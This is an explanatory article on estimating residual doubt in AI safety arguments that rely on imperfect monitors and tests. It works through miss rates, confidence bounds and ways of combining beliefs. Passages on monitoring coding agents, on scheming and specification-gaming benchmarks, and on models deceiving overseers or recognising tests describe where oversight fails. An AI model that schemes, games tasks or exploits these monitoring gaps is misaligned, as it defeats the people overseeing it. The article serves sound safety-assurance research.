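# Quantifying residual doubt in safety arguments that rely on imperfect detectors

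## Safety arguments, detectors and two kinds of uncertainty

A safety argument, or safety case, is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice comes from aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where engineers build to a specification and can list most of the ways a part may fail. It fits AI awkwardly because, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, developers train a large model first and find out afterwards what it can do. AI companies are still moving towards safety arguments. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should come before any further reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models, and it treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards.

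Nobody can tell whether a large model is safe from its design alone, so safety arguments rely on detectors. A detector here is anything meant to flag danger, such as a test before release, a filter on unusual inputs, or a monitor that watches the system at work. All of these sometimes miss. To judge how safe the whole system is, an assessor has to work out what the misses imply for the system, and then estimate the residual doubt, which is the doubt that remains after accounting for all the evidence and countermeasures.

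### The parts of a safety argument

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, build a small hypothetical argument about cyberattacks. Its top claim, which the rest of the argument supports, is that deploying a certain AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A lower-level claim is that if a new type of attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this one, covering incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and emergency shutdown. A successful staff test of the emergency protocol is evidence for the shutdown subclaim.

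The three subclaims do not yet show that the total stays within seven days, because each activity could be quick enough and the work could still wait over a weekend between two of them. So the argument needs a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for a step to be sound. Here the sideclaim is that the activities follow one another without delay. Another sideclaim, that the shutdown test resembled real conditions, connects the test to the subclaim above it. Barrett and colleagues then attach a defeater, which is a specific reason why a claim or a step might be wrong. Their example is evidence that staff under pressure would not follow the protocol. Other defeaters are reasons to doubt the quality of the evidence, or to doubt that the claim follows from it even if the evidence is good.

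In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that sideclaims are often the main source of residual doubt. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and checking safety arguments. Assessors first check the logic, then look for defeaters, and only then, if at all, quantify the remaining doubt.

An argument Google DeepMind published in 2025 shows why that order matters. DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). It reasoned that such harm requires both the stealth of a very skilled human and situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances), and its tests suggested that the model fell short. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised the argument's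 openness but found an undefined term in the top claim ("severe harm"), missing sideclaims and unresolved defeaters. One of their counter-examples is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The outage resulted from privileged access to other people's computers and a failure of ordinary controls, and involved no stealth. If people can do that much damage by accident, the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to do it is doubtful, whatever the test scores were.

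Other developers state their claims in words that express degrees of confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Another, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, serves as a sideclaim for the rest. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that models recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes, which is a defeater for any claim that relies on those tests.

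### Misses, false alarms and coverage

Suppose a company lets an AI coding agent work on its servers and wants to claim that the agent causes serious harm in fewer than one in a million tasks. A monitor checks each action. To test the monitor, people review 1,000 actions by hand and find 20 dangerous ones.

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | 18 | 2 (misses) | 20 |
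| Harmless action | 49 (false alarms) | 931 | 980 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the detector fails to flag (2 of 20, or 10%). Coverage is one minus the miss rate, here 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the detector flags (49 of 980, or 5%). The miss rate is easily confused with the chance that an unflagged action is dangerous. In the table that chance is only 2 in 933, mainly because dangerous actions were rare.

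Lowering a detector's miss rate usually raises its false alarm rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that receives a running safety score for a language model's output and raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more unsafe outputs but also interrupts more safe ones. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, since a monitor that flags every output has a miss rate of zero.

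A miss rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which population it refers to. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a rail system that detects people on the tracks with a sensitivity (another word for coverage) of 99.9999%. That figure applies to people in the environment where the operator expects to run the train. Likewise, 90% coverage on the coding agent's actions means 90% of the dangerous actions in some stated collection, and the figure may be different for other collections.

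### Once per input, once per action, once per model

Three sorts of detector turn up again and again in arguments about AI, and they count their misses over different things.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks each input to a model and flags those unlike the model's training or test data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns cameras that help aircraft land, each input is an image, and the vision model made errors on about 20% of the images in one test set. A model may handle an unusual image correctly and get an ordinary one wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge run-time monitors by the wrong outputs they catch. Their experiments on popular image datasets showed that very good scores at spotting unusual inputs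 can give a false impression of safety. An OOD detector's miss rate is usually the share of unusual inputs it fails to flag, but a safety argument needs to know how many of the inputs that lead to harm are missed.

A monitor checks a system's inputs, reasoning or actions while the system runs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with several layers: probes on the model's internal activations, a second model that reviews, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and finally people. For the coding agent, the natural unit to count is the action, but Schirmer and colleagues count whole output sequences, so one alarm anywhere in an unsafe sequence is a success. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that many monitors report only whether the system has broken a constraint and give no probability of failure. The probability used in the safety argument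 then has to come from another source.

A monitor's error rates on the same data can differ widely depending on whether they are counted per rule or per action, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will badly misjudge the monitor. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested monitors for a company that sells approval software for coding agents. The monitors scored synthetic agent actions against 23 rules, such as "permanently deletes data". One of them, Jev 1.14, working from one-sentence rule definitions, raised a false alarm on 2.49% of the checks where a rule did not apply. It interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions, because each action was checked against 23 rules and any of them could misfire. Miss rates, in contrast, were lower per action. With fuller rule texts, the seven leading models missed between 1.4% and 1.9% of individual rule violations,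 but only 0.5% to 1.3% of hazardous actions went entirely unflagged, because an action that breaks two rules is caught if either one fires.

An evaluation is a test, usually before deployment, for a dangerous capability or tendency in a model. It may contain thousands of questions, but it gives the safety argument only one result per model, a pass or a fail. A miss is a dangerous model that passes, so the miss rate is the fraction that would pass among all the dangerous models that might have taken the test. The developer has at most one of those models. Failing to find a capability on particular tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged that DeepMind's stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter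 in deployment.

Suppose that each of the coding agent's three detectors has a miss rate of 10%. Multiplying these rates would not give a meaningful figure, because one refers to unusual inputs, one to dangerous actions and one to dangerous models. They must first be converted to a common unit, such as the task. That requires knowing how many inputs and actions a task involves, whether a single missed action is enough for serious harm, and how likely the model was to be dangerous in the first place. Estimating each rate is a separate statistical problem. A monitor that misses one action may well catch the next, but a miss by the evaluation affects every later task, because they all run on the dangerous model it passed.

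### Chance in the system and gaps in knowledge

The evaluation also introduces a different kind of uncertainty. A particular model either can or can't sabotage its developer's code without detection, but people don't know which. Bloomfield and Rushby call this epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world. They contrast it with aleatory (they write "aleatoric") uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission. For the coding agent, the aleatory uncertainty is about which of the next million dangerous actions the monitor will miss, while the epistemic uncertainty is about whether the monitor's true miss rate is 10% or 20% and whether the argument omits some route to harm.

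More testing reduces only the epistemic uncertainty. To reduce the aleatory uncertainty, engineers have to change the system, for example by adding a spare sensor.

Software engineers took some time to accept that software failure involves chance. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) recall experts who thought it meaningless to talk about a program's reliability, because a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time. The view that prevailed is that probability is the right way to describe failures, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause them or when those inputs will arrive. Bloomfield and colleagues objected that engineers had gone on to neglect uncertainty in the assessment itself, about whether the assumptions are true, the reasoning is correct and the evidence is strong enough.

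### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

The coding agent's top claim, that serious harm occurs in fewer than one in a million tasks, includes a probability about the system. In older safety engineering, the usual figure of this kind is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. A regulator or developer may also set a risk target, a numerical limit on harm that the system has to meet.

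"We are 95% sure of that" describes how far the evidence and the argument justify belief in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt as one minus that probability. A developer can therefore be 95% confident that harm occurs in fewer than one in a million tasks, where one in a million is the claimed limit on the rate of harm and 95% is the confidence in that claim. The 5% of doubt doesn't specify how often harm occurs if the claim is false. The rate could be one in half a million tasks or one in ten.

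Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster expects sun all day tomorrow, and this forecaster's past predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20. If that record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can add, "I am 95% confident in the forecast." The 95% describes the forecasting process and the reasons behind the forecast. It is separate from the forecast, even when the forecast is itself a probability. A forecaster can check predictions against the weather every day, but developers have made few safety arguments for advanced AI and have even fewer outcomes to check them against, so they have to base their confidence mostly on judgement.

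Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of assessment, which correspond to the two numbers. In an internal assessment, the probability is part of the top claim, as with the pfd of some nuclear systems, and the argument has to establish it step by step from probabilistic evidence. In an external assessment, the top claim carries no probability ("the system is correct"), and assessors estimate from outside the argument how strongly they believe the claim. The two can be combined, with aleatory uncertainty handled inside the argument and epistemic uncertainty outside it. The claim about the coding agent combines them in this way. Barrett and colleagues also mention an indirect route, in which a developer follows a standard that attaches a probability to a given level of rigour, but they found no such standard for frontier AI.

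A developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. The strong claim that "the system poses no cyber risk" deserves little confidence, but it is easier to believe that "the chance of a loss above so many billions is no more than so many percent." Assessors of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain faced this choice over the software in the reactor's protection system. According to Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, doubts about the quality of the software's development process led the assessors to raise the claimed probability of failure on demand by a factor of ten.

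Researchers disagree about how to get from imperfect detectors to either number, though Robin Bloomfield has co-written work behind three of the four main positions. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered guardrails around generative AI, takes detectors' measured miss rates as inputs and multiplies them where the detectors fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby have assessors state their confidence in each part of a logically sound argument and combine these beliefs upwards. In harder cases they use a Bayesian belief network, a graph of uncertain quantities that updates all of them when someone observes one. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues ask experts only for the few beliefs they are willing to state and claim no more than the worst case compatible with those beliefs. This approach is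 called conservative Bayesian inference. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues declined to give a single number because DeepMind's tests overlapped and they thought the likelihoods too subjective to print. They instead graded the evidence in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

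## Measuring each detector and multiplying the miss rates

Multiplying measured rates is the simplest of the four positions to state. An AI system does harm when something dangerous happens and the detector fails to catch it, so

harm rate = rate of dangerous events × miss rate

For a single detector, this product is exact if every missed event does harm, and an upper limit if only some do. It follows from the definition of conditional probability and doesn't assume independence, as long as both factors refer to the same population of events. In the review of 1,000 actions by the coding agent, 2% were dangerous and the monitor missed 10% of those, which gives 0.2%, or the 2 missed actions in the table. A second detector adds a third factor, its miss rate on the events that the first one missed. Using the second detector's overall miss rate instead assumes that the two fail independently,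 which is often doubtful.

### What separate measurement saves

The main argument for this view is that it reduces the amount of testing needed. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the coding agent causes serious harm in fewer than one in a million tasks, a developer would need to watch about three million tasks without seeing any. The developer could instead show that the agent attempts something dangerous in at most one task in 10,000, and that the monitor misses at most 1% of dangerous actions. Multiplying these rates again gives one in a million. The first claim requires about 37,000 ordinary tasks with no dangerous attempt, and the second requires about 370 dangerous actions with no miss, which together is roughly one eightieth of the testing. These figures give 97.5% confidence in each claim, so that the chance of either being wrong is at most 5%.

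The saving in tasks depends on how the developer gets the 370 dangerous actions. If they occur naturally in one of every 10,000 tasks, finding 370 would take 3.7 million tasks, more than the direct test needs. So the developer has to write them, provoke them or collect them from elsewhere, and then argue that the monitor would catch natural ones just as reliably. Someone also has to check the 37,000 ordinary tasks without relying on the monitor, since it can't count the dangerous actions it misses.

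Measuring the factors separately also lets the developer see what to fix. If the product is too high because the monitor misses 30% of dangerous actions, a better monitor will lower it, and the developer can test that monitor on the same dangerous actions without repeating the 37,000 tasks.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, reaches a similar position from safety engineering. Burton defines a safety-related failure as a wrong output from the model that later processing fails to compensate for, which matches the multiplication formula. Burton argues that measuring the whole system's failure rate will typically not be enough, because a lower target requires a more exact estimate and failures aren't spread evenly over the possible inputs. If assessors know how well the run-time measures stop errors, they can extrapolate from the model's errors to the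 system's failures. Burton also concedes that nobody can fully describe the mix of situations a system such as a self-driving car will meet, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation. Each factor in the product is therefore an approximation too.

### Putting an upper limit on a miss rate

The coding agent's monitor missed 2 dangerous actions out of 20. A safety argument shouldn't use 10% as the miss rate, because a considerably worse monitor could easily have produced the same result by luck. The usual remedy is the exact binomial upper bound. If the true miss rate is *p* and the test cases are independent, the number of misses among *n* dangerous cases follows a binomial distribution. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing so few misses has dropped to 5%. For *k* observed misses it is the solution of

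P(*k* or fewer misses in *n* cases, given *p*) = 0.05

With 2 misses in 20, the bound is about 28%. If there are no misses, the equation simplifies to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Dangerous test cases | Misses | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 28% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 14% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1% |

The 980 harmless actions in the review don't appear in this calculation. They help estimate the false alarm rate, but a developer who reports testing a monitor on these 1,000 actions has tested its miss rate on only the 20 harmful ones. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) make the same point about a car's stop-sign recogniser in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*. Testers don't need pictures without stop signs to find out how often the recogniser overlooks one.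 Near-copies also add little. Twenty rewordings of one attack are closer to a single test case than to 20, because a monitor that misses one will probably miss the rest.

This arithmetic gives weak bounds for evaluations before release, because each test case is a whole model. If a developer deliberately builds ten dangerous models and the evaluation catches all ten, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 26%. Even that figure optimistically assumes that the ten resemble whatever dangerous model the developer might build by accident.

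### Misses that come to light later

All of this assumes that somebody knows which cases were dangerous. In medicine, this often becomes clear later. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, report a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists supported by AI read the scans of one group, and two radiologists without AI read those of the other. Doctors then recorded the interval cancers, those found between one screening and the next, to see what the screening had missed. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, so the miss rates were 19.5% and 26.2%.

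The trial recorded 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that was not statistically significant. If both groups had contained the same number of cancers, the drop in the miss rate from 26.2% to 19.5% would have meant about a quarter fewer. Much of the improvement in the miss rate therefore came from extra cancers found at screening, some of which might not otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening. A slow-growing cancer that radiologists miss may be left out of the count. Miss rates based on follow-up depend on how long the follow-up lasts and which misses are later discovered.

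AI deception has no obvious counterpart to the interval cancer, because a missed tumour may grow until the patient notices it, while a model that successfully deceives its overseers gives them no reason to look again. The closest equivalent is an incident investigation that traces visible damage back to an action the monitor passed. This finds only the misses that caused visible damage, and a system with a target rate of one in a million tasks should have very few of those.

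Random audits are more productive. In the coding agent's case, reviewers checked the 933 actions that raised no alarm and found 2 dangerous ones. Developers can also keep old logs and run better detectors over them later. Both methods still miss some dangerous actions, and a deception good enough to fool the reviewers isn't counted. Audits and incident reports therefore give only a lower bound on the miss rate, while the safety argument needs an upper bound.

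Planted cases avoid that problem because a developer who instructs or trains a model to deceive knows the truth in advance. The binomial bound then applies, but only to the kinds of deception the developer planted. A sensible policy would combine planted cases with audits and treat any disagreement between them as a warning.

Whoever does this must also check the monitor's judgments against evidence from outside the monitor. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a system that continually estimates a deployed AI system's risk and learns from past cases. It stores a suspicious interaction as a provisional record and uses it as a training example only after later evidence, such as an audit or an incident report, supports the diagnosis. This keeps the system from training on its own unconfirmed diagnoses as if they were correct.

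### A run-time check on a stop-sign recogniser

Kläs and colleagues use a measured detection rate to support a safety claim. Their example is a machine-learning component that reports whether an image from a car's camera shows a stop sign. The dangerous failure is reporting "no stop sign" when there is one, without warning that the answer may be wrong. The target is to show with 99.99% confidence that the probability of this failure is below 0.002.

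If testing is the only evidence, the component must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images that contain one. This observed failure rate of under 0.15% is stricter than the 0.2% limit it supports because the required confidence is very high.

The test images come from German public roads, but the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues put the probability of such out-of-scope use at 0.0005, estimated from fleet data and how often signs have changed in the past. Since nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, they assume that the component always fails there. These assumed failures take up a quarter of the target, so the failure rate allowed in testing falls to about 0.0015.

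Now the developer adds a run-time check that flags answers likely to be wrong, so that the car can slow down or hand over to the driver. At a failure rate of about 0.002, the 100,000 test images contain about 200 failures. Suppose the check catches 85 of them, or 42.5%. What the argument needs is a lower bound on detection, and at 99.99% confidence that bound is only about 0.30. The formula is

probability of an unsafe outcome ≤ *f* × (1 − *s* − *d*) + *s*

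where *f* is the upper bound on the failure rate from testing, *s* is the probability of out-of-scope use and *d* is the lower bound on detection. Setting the left side to 0.002 and solving for *f* gives

*f* = (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005 − 0.30) ≈ 0.0021

The component may therefore fail about 43% more often in testing than it could without the check. In terms of miss rates, the check let through 57.5% of the failures in the test, the argument allows for 70%, and 0.0021 × 0.70 + 0.0005 comes back to about 0.002. (Strictly, the formula gives the check slightly too much credit, because *d* applies only to in-scope driving and should shrink by the factor 1 − *s*. And two bounds that each hold with 99.99% confidence hold together with only 99.98%. Neither changes the rounded figures.)

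The check's detection rate is easier to measure when the model fails often. If a better model had failed only 20 times in the test and the check had caught 9 of those failures, a slightly larger share than before, the lower bound on the detection rate would be about 0.11. Improving the model reduces the first factor in the product, but it also leaves fewer failures from which to estimate the second, unless testers look for more.

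Kläs and colleagues then add a check on the car's position. They suppose that driving outside Germany accounts for half of all out-of-scope use and that satellite positioning detects it 99% of the time, so the car detects 49.5% of out-of-scope use overall. Finally, they correct for wrong labels in the test data.

| What the argument takes into account | Highest failure rate allowed in testing |
|---|---|
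| Testing alone | 0.0020 |
| Also out-of-scope use | 0.0015 |
| Also the run-time check | 0.0021 |
| Also the position check | 0.0025 |
| Also 0.1% wrong labels | 0.0015 |

In the last row, Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every wrong label hides a real failure. One wrong label in 1,000 then cancels everything the two checks had gained. In the simplest version, which uses testing alone, the number of failures must stay below 64, whereas the earlier limit was 149. Wrong labels may be a bigger problem for coding agents, since their dangerous actions are presumably harder to label than stop signs.

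### Out-of-distribution detectors

The calculation can include the position check because the developer knows exactly what it is meant to detect and can estimate how often it works. Kläs and colleagues say they know of no reasonable way to justify an absolute detection rate for a learned OOD detector, because testers have a representative sample of inputs from inside the intended scope but none from outside it. Testers can measure its false alarm rate and compare the detector with others on particular datasets. Kläs and colleagues still recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence, but leaving them out of the calculation.

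Even if developers knew that rate, it would describe unusual inputs, not errors. In an older study, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts every other. They could do this because they had built the test sets and knew which images were which. They ran two image classifiers on 27 datasets, made by combining each of three standard image collections with nine kinds of unusual data. The errors the perfect detector missed were the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images. Where the unusual images showed kinds of objects the classifier had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases. It did worse with images that were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to fool the classifier.

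Those classifiers and image collections were already standard in 2022, so the 7% shouldn't be applied to a modern system. But the same gap occurs with any model that makes mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Testers must also choose what counts as "unusual." In one of Guérin and colleagues' examples, a classifier got 94% of the original images right, 80% after some brightening and 38% after a lot. The detector's miss rate depends on where testers set the threshold for calling a brightened image out-of-distribution.

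*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews the field since then and distinguishes several situations that a single rate would combine. Its example is a traffic-sign recogniser for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions covered by the car's safety claim. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training data contained too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn some other sign because of how it was trained, even though the data were adequate. A safety argument may rely on an OOD detector in all three situations, but good performance on Chinese signs is not evidence of good performance in the other two.

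Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* that the scores researchers usually use to rank these detectors don't establish safety claims. They suggest that it may be enough to show that the model's error rate stays below a set limit on the inputs the detector accepts, with statistical hypothesis tests giving the confidence in that result. This avoids having to define "unusual". The same result then comes from multiplying the share of inputs the detector accepts by the error rate on those inputs. In the coding agent's review, 933 of 1,000 actions passed without an alarm and 2 of those 933 were dangerous, which again gives 2 in 1,000.

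The binomial bound works here too and gives at most about 0.7% dangerous actions among those that pass. But testers now have to sample accepted inputs as they naturally occur, so they can no longer reduce the amount of testing by staging dangerous cases. For a target of one in a million, this takes most of the effort of testing the whole system. Cheng and colleagues also want the operating conditions described by features that a detector could recognise. If a car is approved only for Munich, an image-based detector is unlikely to tell Munich from another German city, so a position check would work better.

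### Language models as monitors

Dangerous cases are easier to stage for monitors that read text. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 responses to questions, coding tasks and reasoning problems. The responses come in pairs for the same task, one with misbehaviour and one without. Each monitor's miss rate is therefore measured on 1,505 cases, and its false alarm rate on the other 1,505.

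The misbehaviour falls into three types. The first is safety and permission violations, such as harmful answers and insecure code. For the second, sycophancy and bias, Yang and colleagues planted a misleading hint and kept a response only if the model had answered correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it. For the third, specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole and leaves the real problem unsolved, they wrote tasks with loopholes and kept a response only if two experts agreed that the model had gamed the task. Requiring agreement makes the labels trustworthy but removes the cases on which experts would disagree, which are probably the hardest for monitors.

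Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). When Yang and colleagues asked the monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts, the monitors missed fewer of the plain safety violations but raised many more false alarms. Quoting evidence helped little with sycophancy, where the misbehaviour may be spread through a long chain of reasoning. Most of the 22 models cost less than $10 per million output tokens, so stronger monitors may well do better.

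Yang and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to be a better monitor. After training on insecure code, its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on all 153,581 of their examples, the model missed 70% of unfamiliar specification gaming, up from 49% before any training.

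A single miss rate for that monitor would mean very little, because the rate depends on the mix of dangerous responses in deployment. The monitor would miss 8.6% of them if nine out of ten were insecure code and the tenth was specification gaming, but 77.4% if the proportions were reversed. A larger benchmark would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about the mix. Sampling error is small by comparison, at most about five percentage points either way with the benchmark's 438 cases of specification gaming.

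The multiplication formula can cope with this if the developer applies it to each type of danger separately:

harm rate = sum over types of (rate of that type × miss rate for that type)

A developer who knows the overall rate of dangerous events, but not how those events divide among the types of misbehaviour, can use the highest miss rate on the list, here 86%. That is safe only if the list is complete, because a type of misbehaviour that nobody thought of has no measured frequency or miss rate.

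### Choosing the miss rate in advance

A developer can choose a monitor's miss rate first and set the alarm threshold to achieve it, instead of measuring the rate the monitor already has. Schirmer and colleagues describe two ways of doing this for a monitor that raises an alarm when a safety score drops below a threshold. Both use a calibration set, which is a collection of outputs already known to be safe or unsafe. Only the unsafe outputs matter for controlling misses.

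One method, conformal risk control, tries out thresholds on the *n* unsafe outputs and counts the misses *k* at each. It picks the lowest threshold, and so the one with the fewest false alarms, for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target miss rate

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next unsafe output as a possible miss. The method guarantees that the miss rate stays within the target on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. But a developer draws only one set and may be unlucky. The other method therefore uses an upper confidence bound instead of the simple fraction, which keeps the miss rate within the target for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets, say 5%.

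The difference is large when unsafe outputs are scarce. With 20 unsafe outputs, a threshold that misses 2 meets a target miss rate of 3/21, or 14%, on average. For 95% confidence, the developer would have to set the target at 28%, the binomial bound given earlier. With no misses, a 1% target requires at least 99 unsafe outputs under the averaging method and about 300 under the exact binomial bound.

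Both guarantees assume that calibration and deployment outputs are exchangeable, roughly meaning that they behave like random draws from one pool. Staged attacks and natural misbehaviour rarely come from the same pool, and the pool may change after release. When the assumption holds, the guarantees apply to any safety score, even a useless one, because the monitor can still meet its target by flagging nearly everything.

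The quality of the score affects the number of false alarms. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments on mathematical problems, the miss rate stayed at the prescribed level, but low target miss rates brought many false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, had more false alarms than a Mistral model that solved 26%. When the researchers instead controlled false alarms, allowing about 30%, a separate model trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of the Mistral model's wrong solutions. A score that needed no separate model, based on the probabilities the Mistral model had assigned to its own words, caught about half.

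A threshold set this way comes with a known guarantee on the miss rate, which is the second factor in the product. If dangerous outputs occur in at most one task in 10,000 and the threshold holds misses to 1%, the one-in-a-million claim follows. The tradeoff is however many interruptions the false alarms cause.

### When only the false negatives are left

Banerjee and Raju's *CENTRY* applies similar reasoning to a system that adjusts an AI while it runs. The system can't observe the true risk. From the AI's behaviour it infers a risk rating for each of three sources (training data, hardware and the model itself), and it intervenes, for instance by restricting tools or requiring human approval, to keep the ratings below set thresholds. Each source also has a budget, the largest true risk that the operator will accept. Banerjee and Raju prove that

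P(true risk exceeds its budget) ≤ *η* + *α*

where *α* bounds the chance that the rating exceeds its threshold, and *η* bounds the chance that the true risk exceeds its budget while the rating stays within its threshold. The proof only has to split the bad outcome in two, according to whether the rating gave it away.

If the system can always find an intervention that keeps the ratings within their thresholds, even after allowing for errors in its predictions, then *α* drops out and only *η* remains. The system can then be unsafe only while looking safe. This condition is demanding, since such an intervention may not exist.

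Banerjee and Raju's dangerous false-negative rate, *η*, is the probability that danger occurs and the monitor misses it. It therefore corresponds to the whole product in the multiplication formula, not to a miss rate alone. A monitor that misses every danger still has a tiny *η* if danger is rare. So an operator can't measure *η* on a safe system and reuse it for a riskier one, and Banerjee and Raju say that it has to be calibrated for each system.

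Calibration would take a lot of work. To keep the total chance of exceeding any budget below 1% over 100 time steps, with three sources of risk, the 300 values of *η* must add up to no more than 0.01, or about one in 30,000 each. Showing with 95% confidence that a single value is that low would take about 90,000 independent trials without a dangerous false negative. In each trial, someone would need a way to determine the true risk without relying on the rating.

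## Combining beliefs in structured arguments and Bayesian networks

A developer can stage dangerous actions and count how many a monitor misses, but can't run trials to measure how often a threat model like this one turns out to be incomplete, or how often staff would refuse to shut down a profitable system. Another approach is to express people's beliefs about such things as subjective probabilities and work out what they jointly imply for the top claim.

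Bloomfield and Rushby published a revised set of rules for combining beliefs in December 2025. The calculation starts with the claims that rest directly on evidence and moves up the argument one step at a time. Assessors use the numbers to grade an argument only after they have checked its logic and dealt with its defeaters, so a high number can't make up for failing those checks.

### When every subclaim has to hold

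Suppose a claim follows only if all of its subclaims are true. The step then breaks down if at least one subclaim is false, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So

doubt in the claim ≤ sum of the doubts in its subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby use an example with three subclaims, which have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The doubts are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, which add up to 0.45, so confidence in the claim is at least 0.55. This sum-of-doubts rule holds however the subclaims are related. It is one of the Fréchet bounds, which give the lowest and highest probability a combination of events can have when only the separate probabilities are known. The matching upper bound is 0.8, because the probability that all three subclaims are true can't exceed the probability of the least likely one.

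If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all three hold is the product of the confidences, 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.612. If each subclaim builds on the ones before it, the assessor needs conditional probabilities, and the rule becomes a chain:

confidence = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the second subclaim has a probability of 0.89 if the first is true, and that the third has a probability of 0.95 if the first two are true. Since the first has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761. This is higher than the product of their unconditional probabilities because, in this example, the truth of each subclaim makes the next more likely.

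Barrett and colleagues tried both the sum of doubts and the product of confidences on their argument about taking an AI system offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack. They made up confidence values for illustration and reduced them for doubts about the sideclaims. That left 48% for detecting the attack within a day, 81% for revising the safety case within five days and 56% for shutting the system down within a day. The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum gives no lower bound above zero on confidence in the overall claim. The product of the confidences is about 22%, or 20% after a further allowance for doubt about the sideclaim that there are no delays between the activities.

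Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example and concluded that 22% is exact because the subclaims already form a chain. For instance, the five days for revising the safety case start when someone detects the attack. This reasoning holds only if whoever supplied the 81% was thinking of cases in which detection had worked. Barrett and colleagues point out that the three activities may share a budget, staff and research, so success in one is probably informative about the others.

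Even if the 22% figure were correct, it would be the probability that every activity meets its own deadline, while the parent claim requires only that they all finish within seven days. If detection takes two days and the shutdown takes an hour, the developer has missed one deadline but can still finish within the week. Confidence in the seven-day claim should therefore be somewhat higher than 22%.

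Barrett and colleagues also ran the calculation backwards. Their fragment has seven components that need a number: three pieces of evidence, a sideclaim for each, and the sideclaim about delays. For 95% confidence in the fragment, with equal confidence *p* in each component, the two rules require

product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9927

sum of doubts: 7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9929

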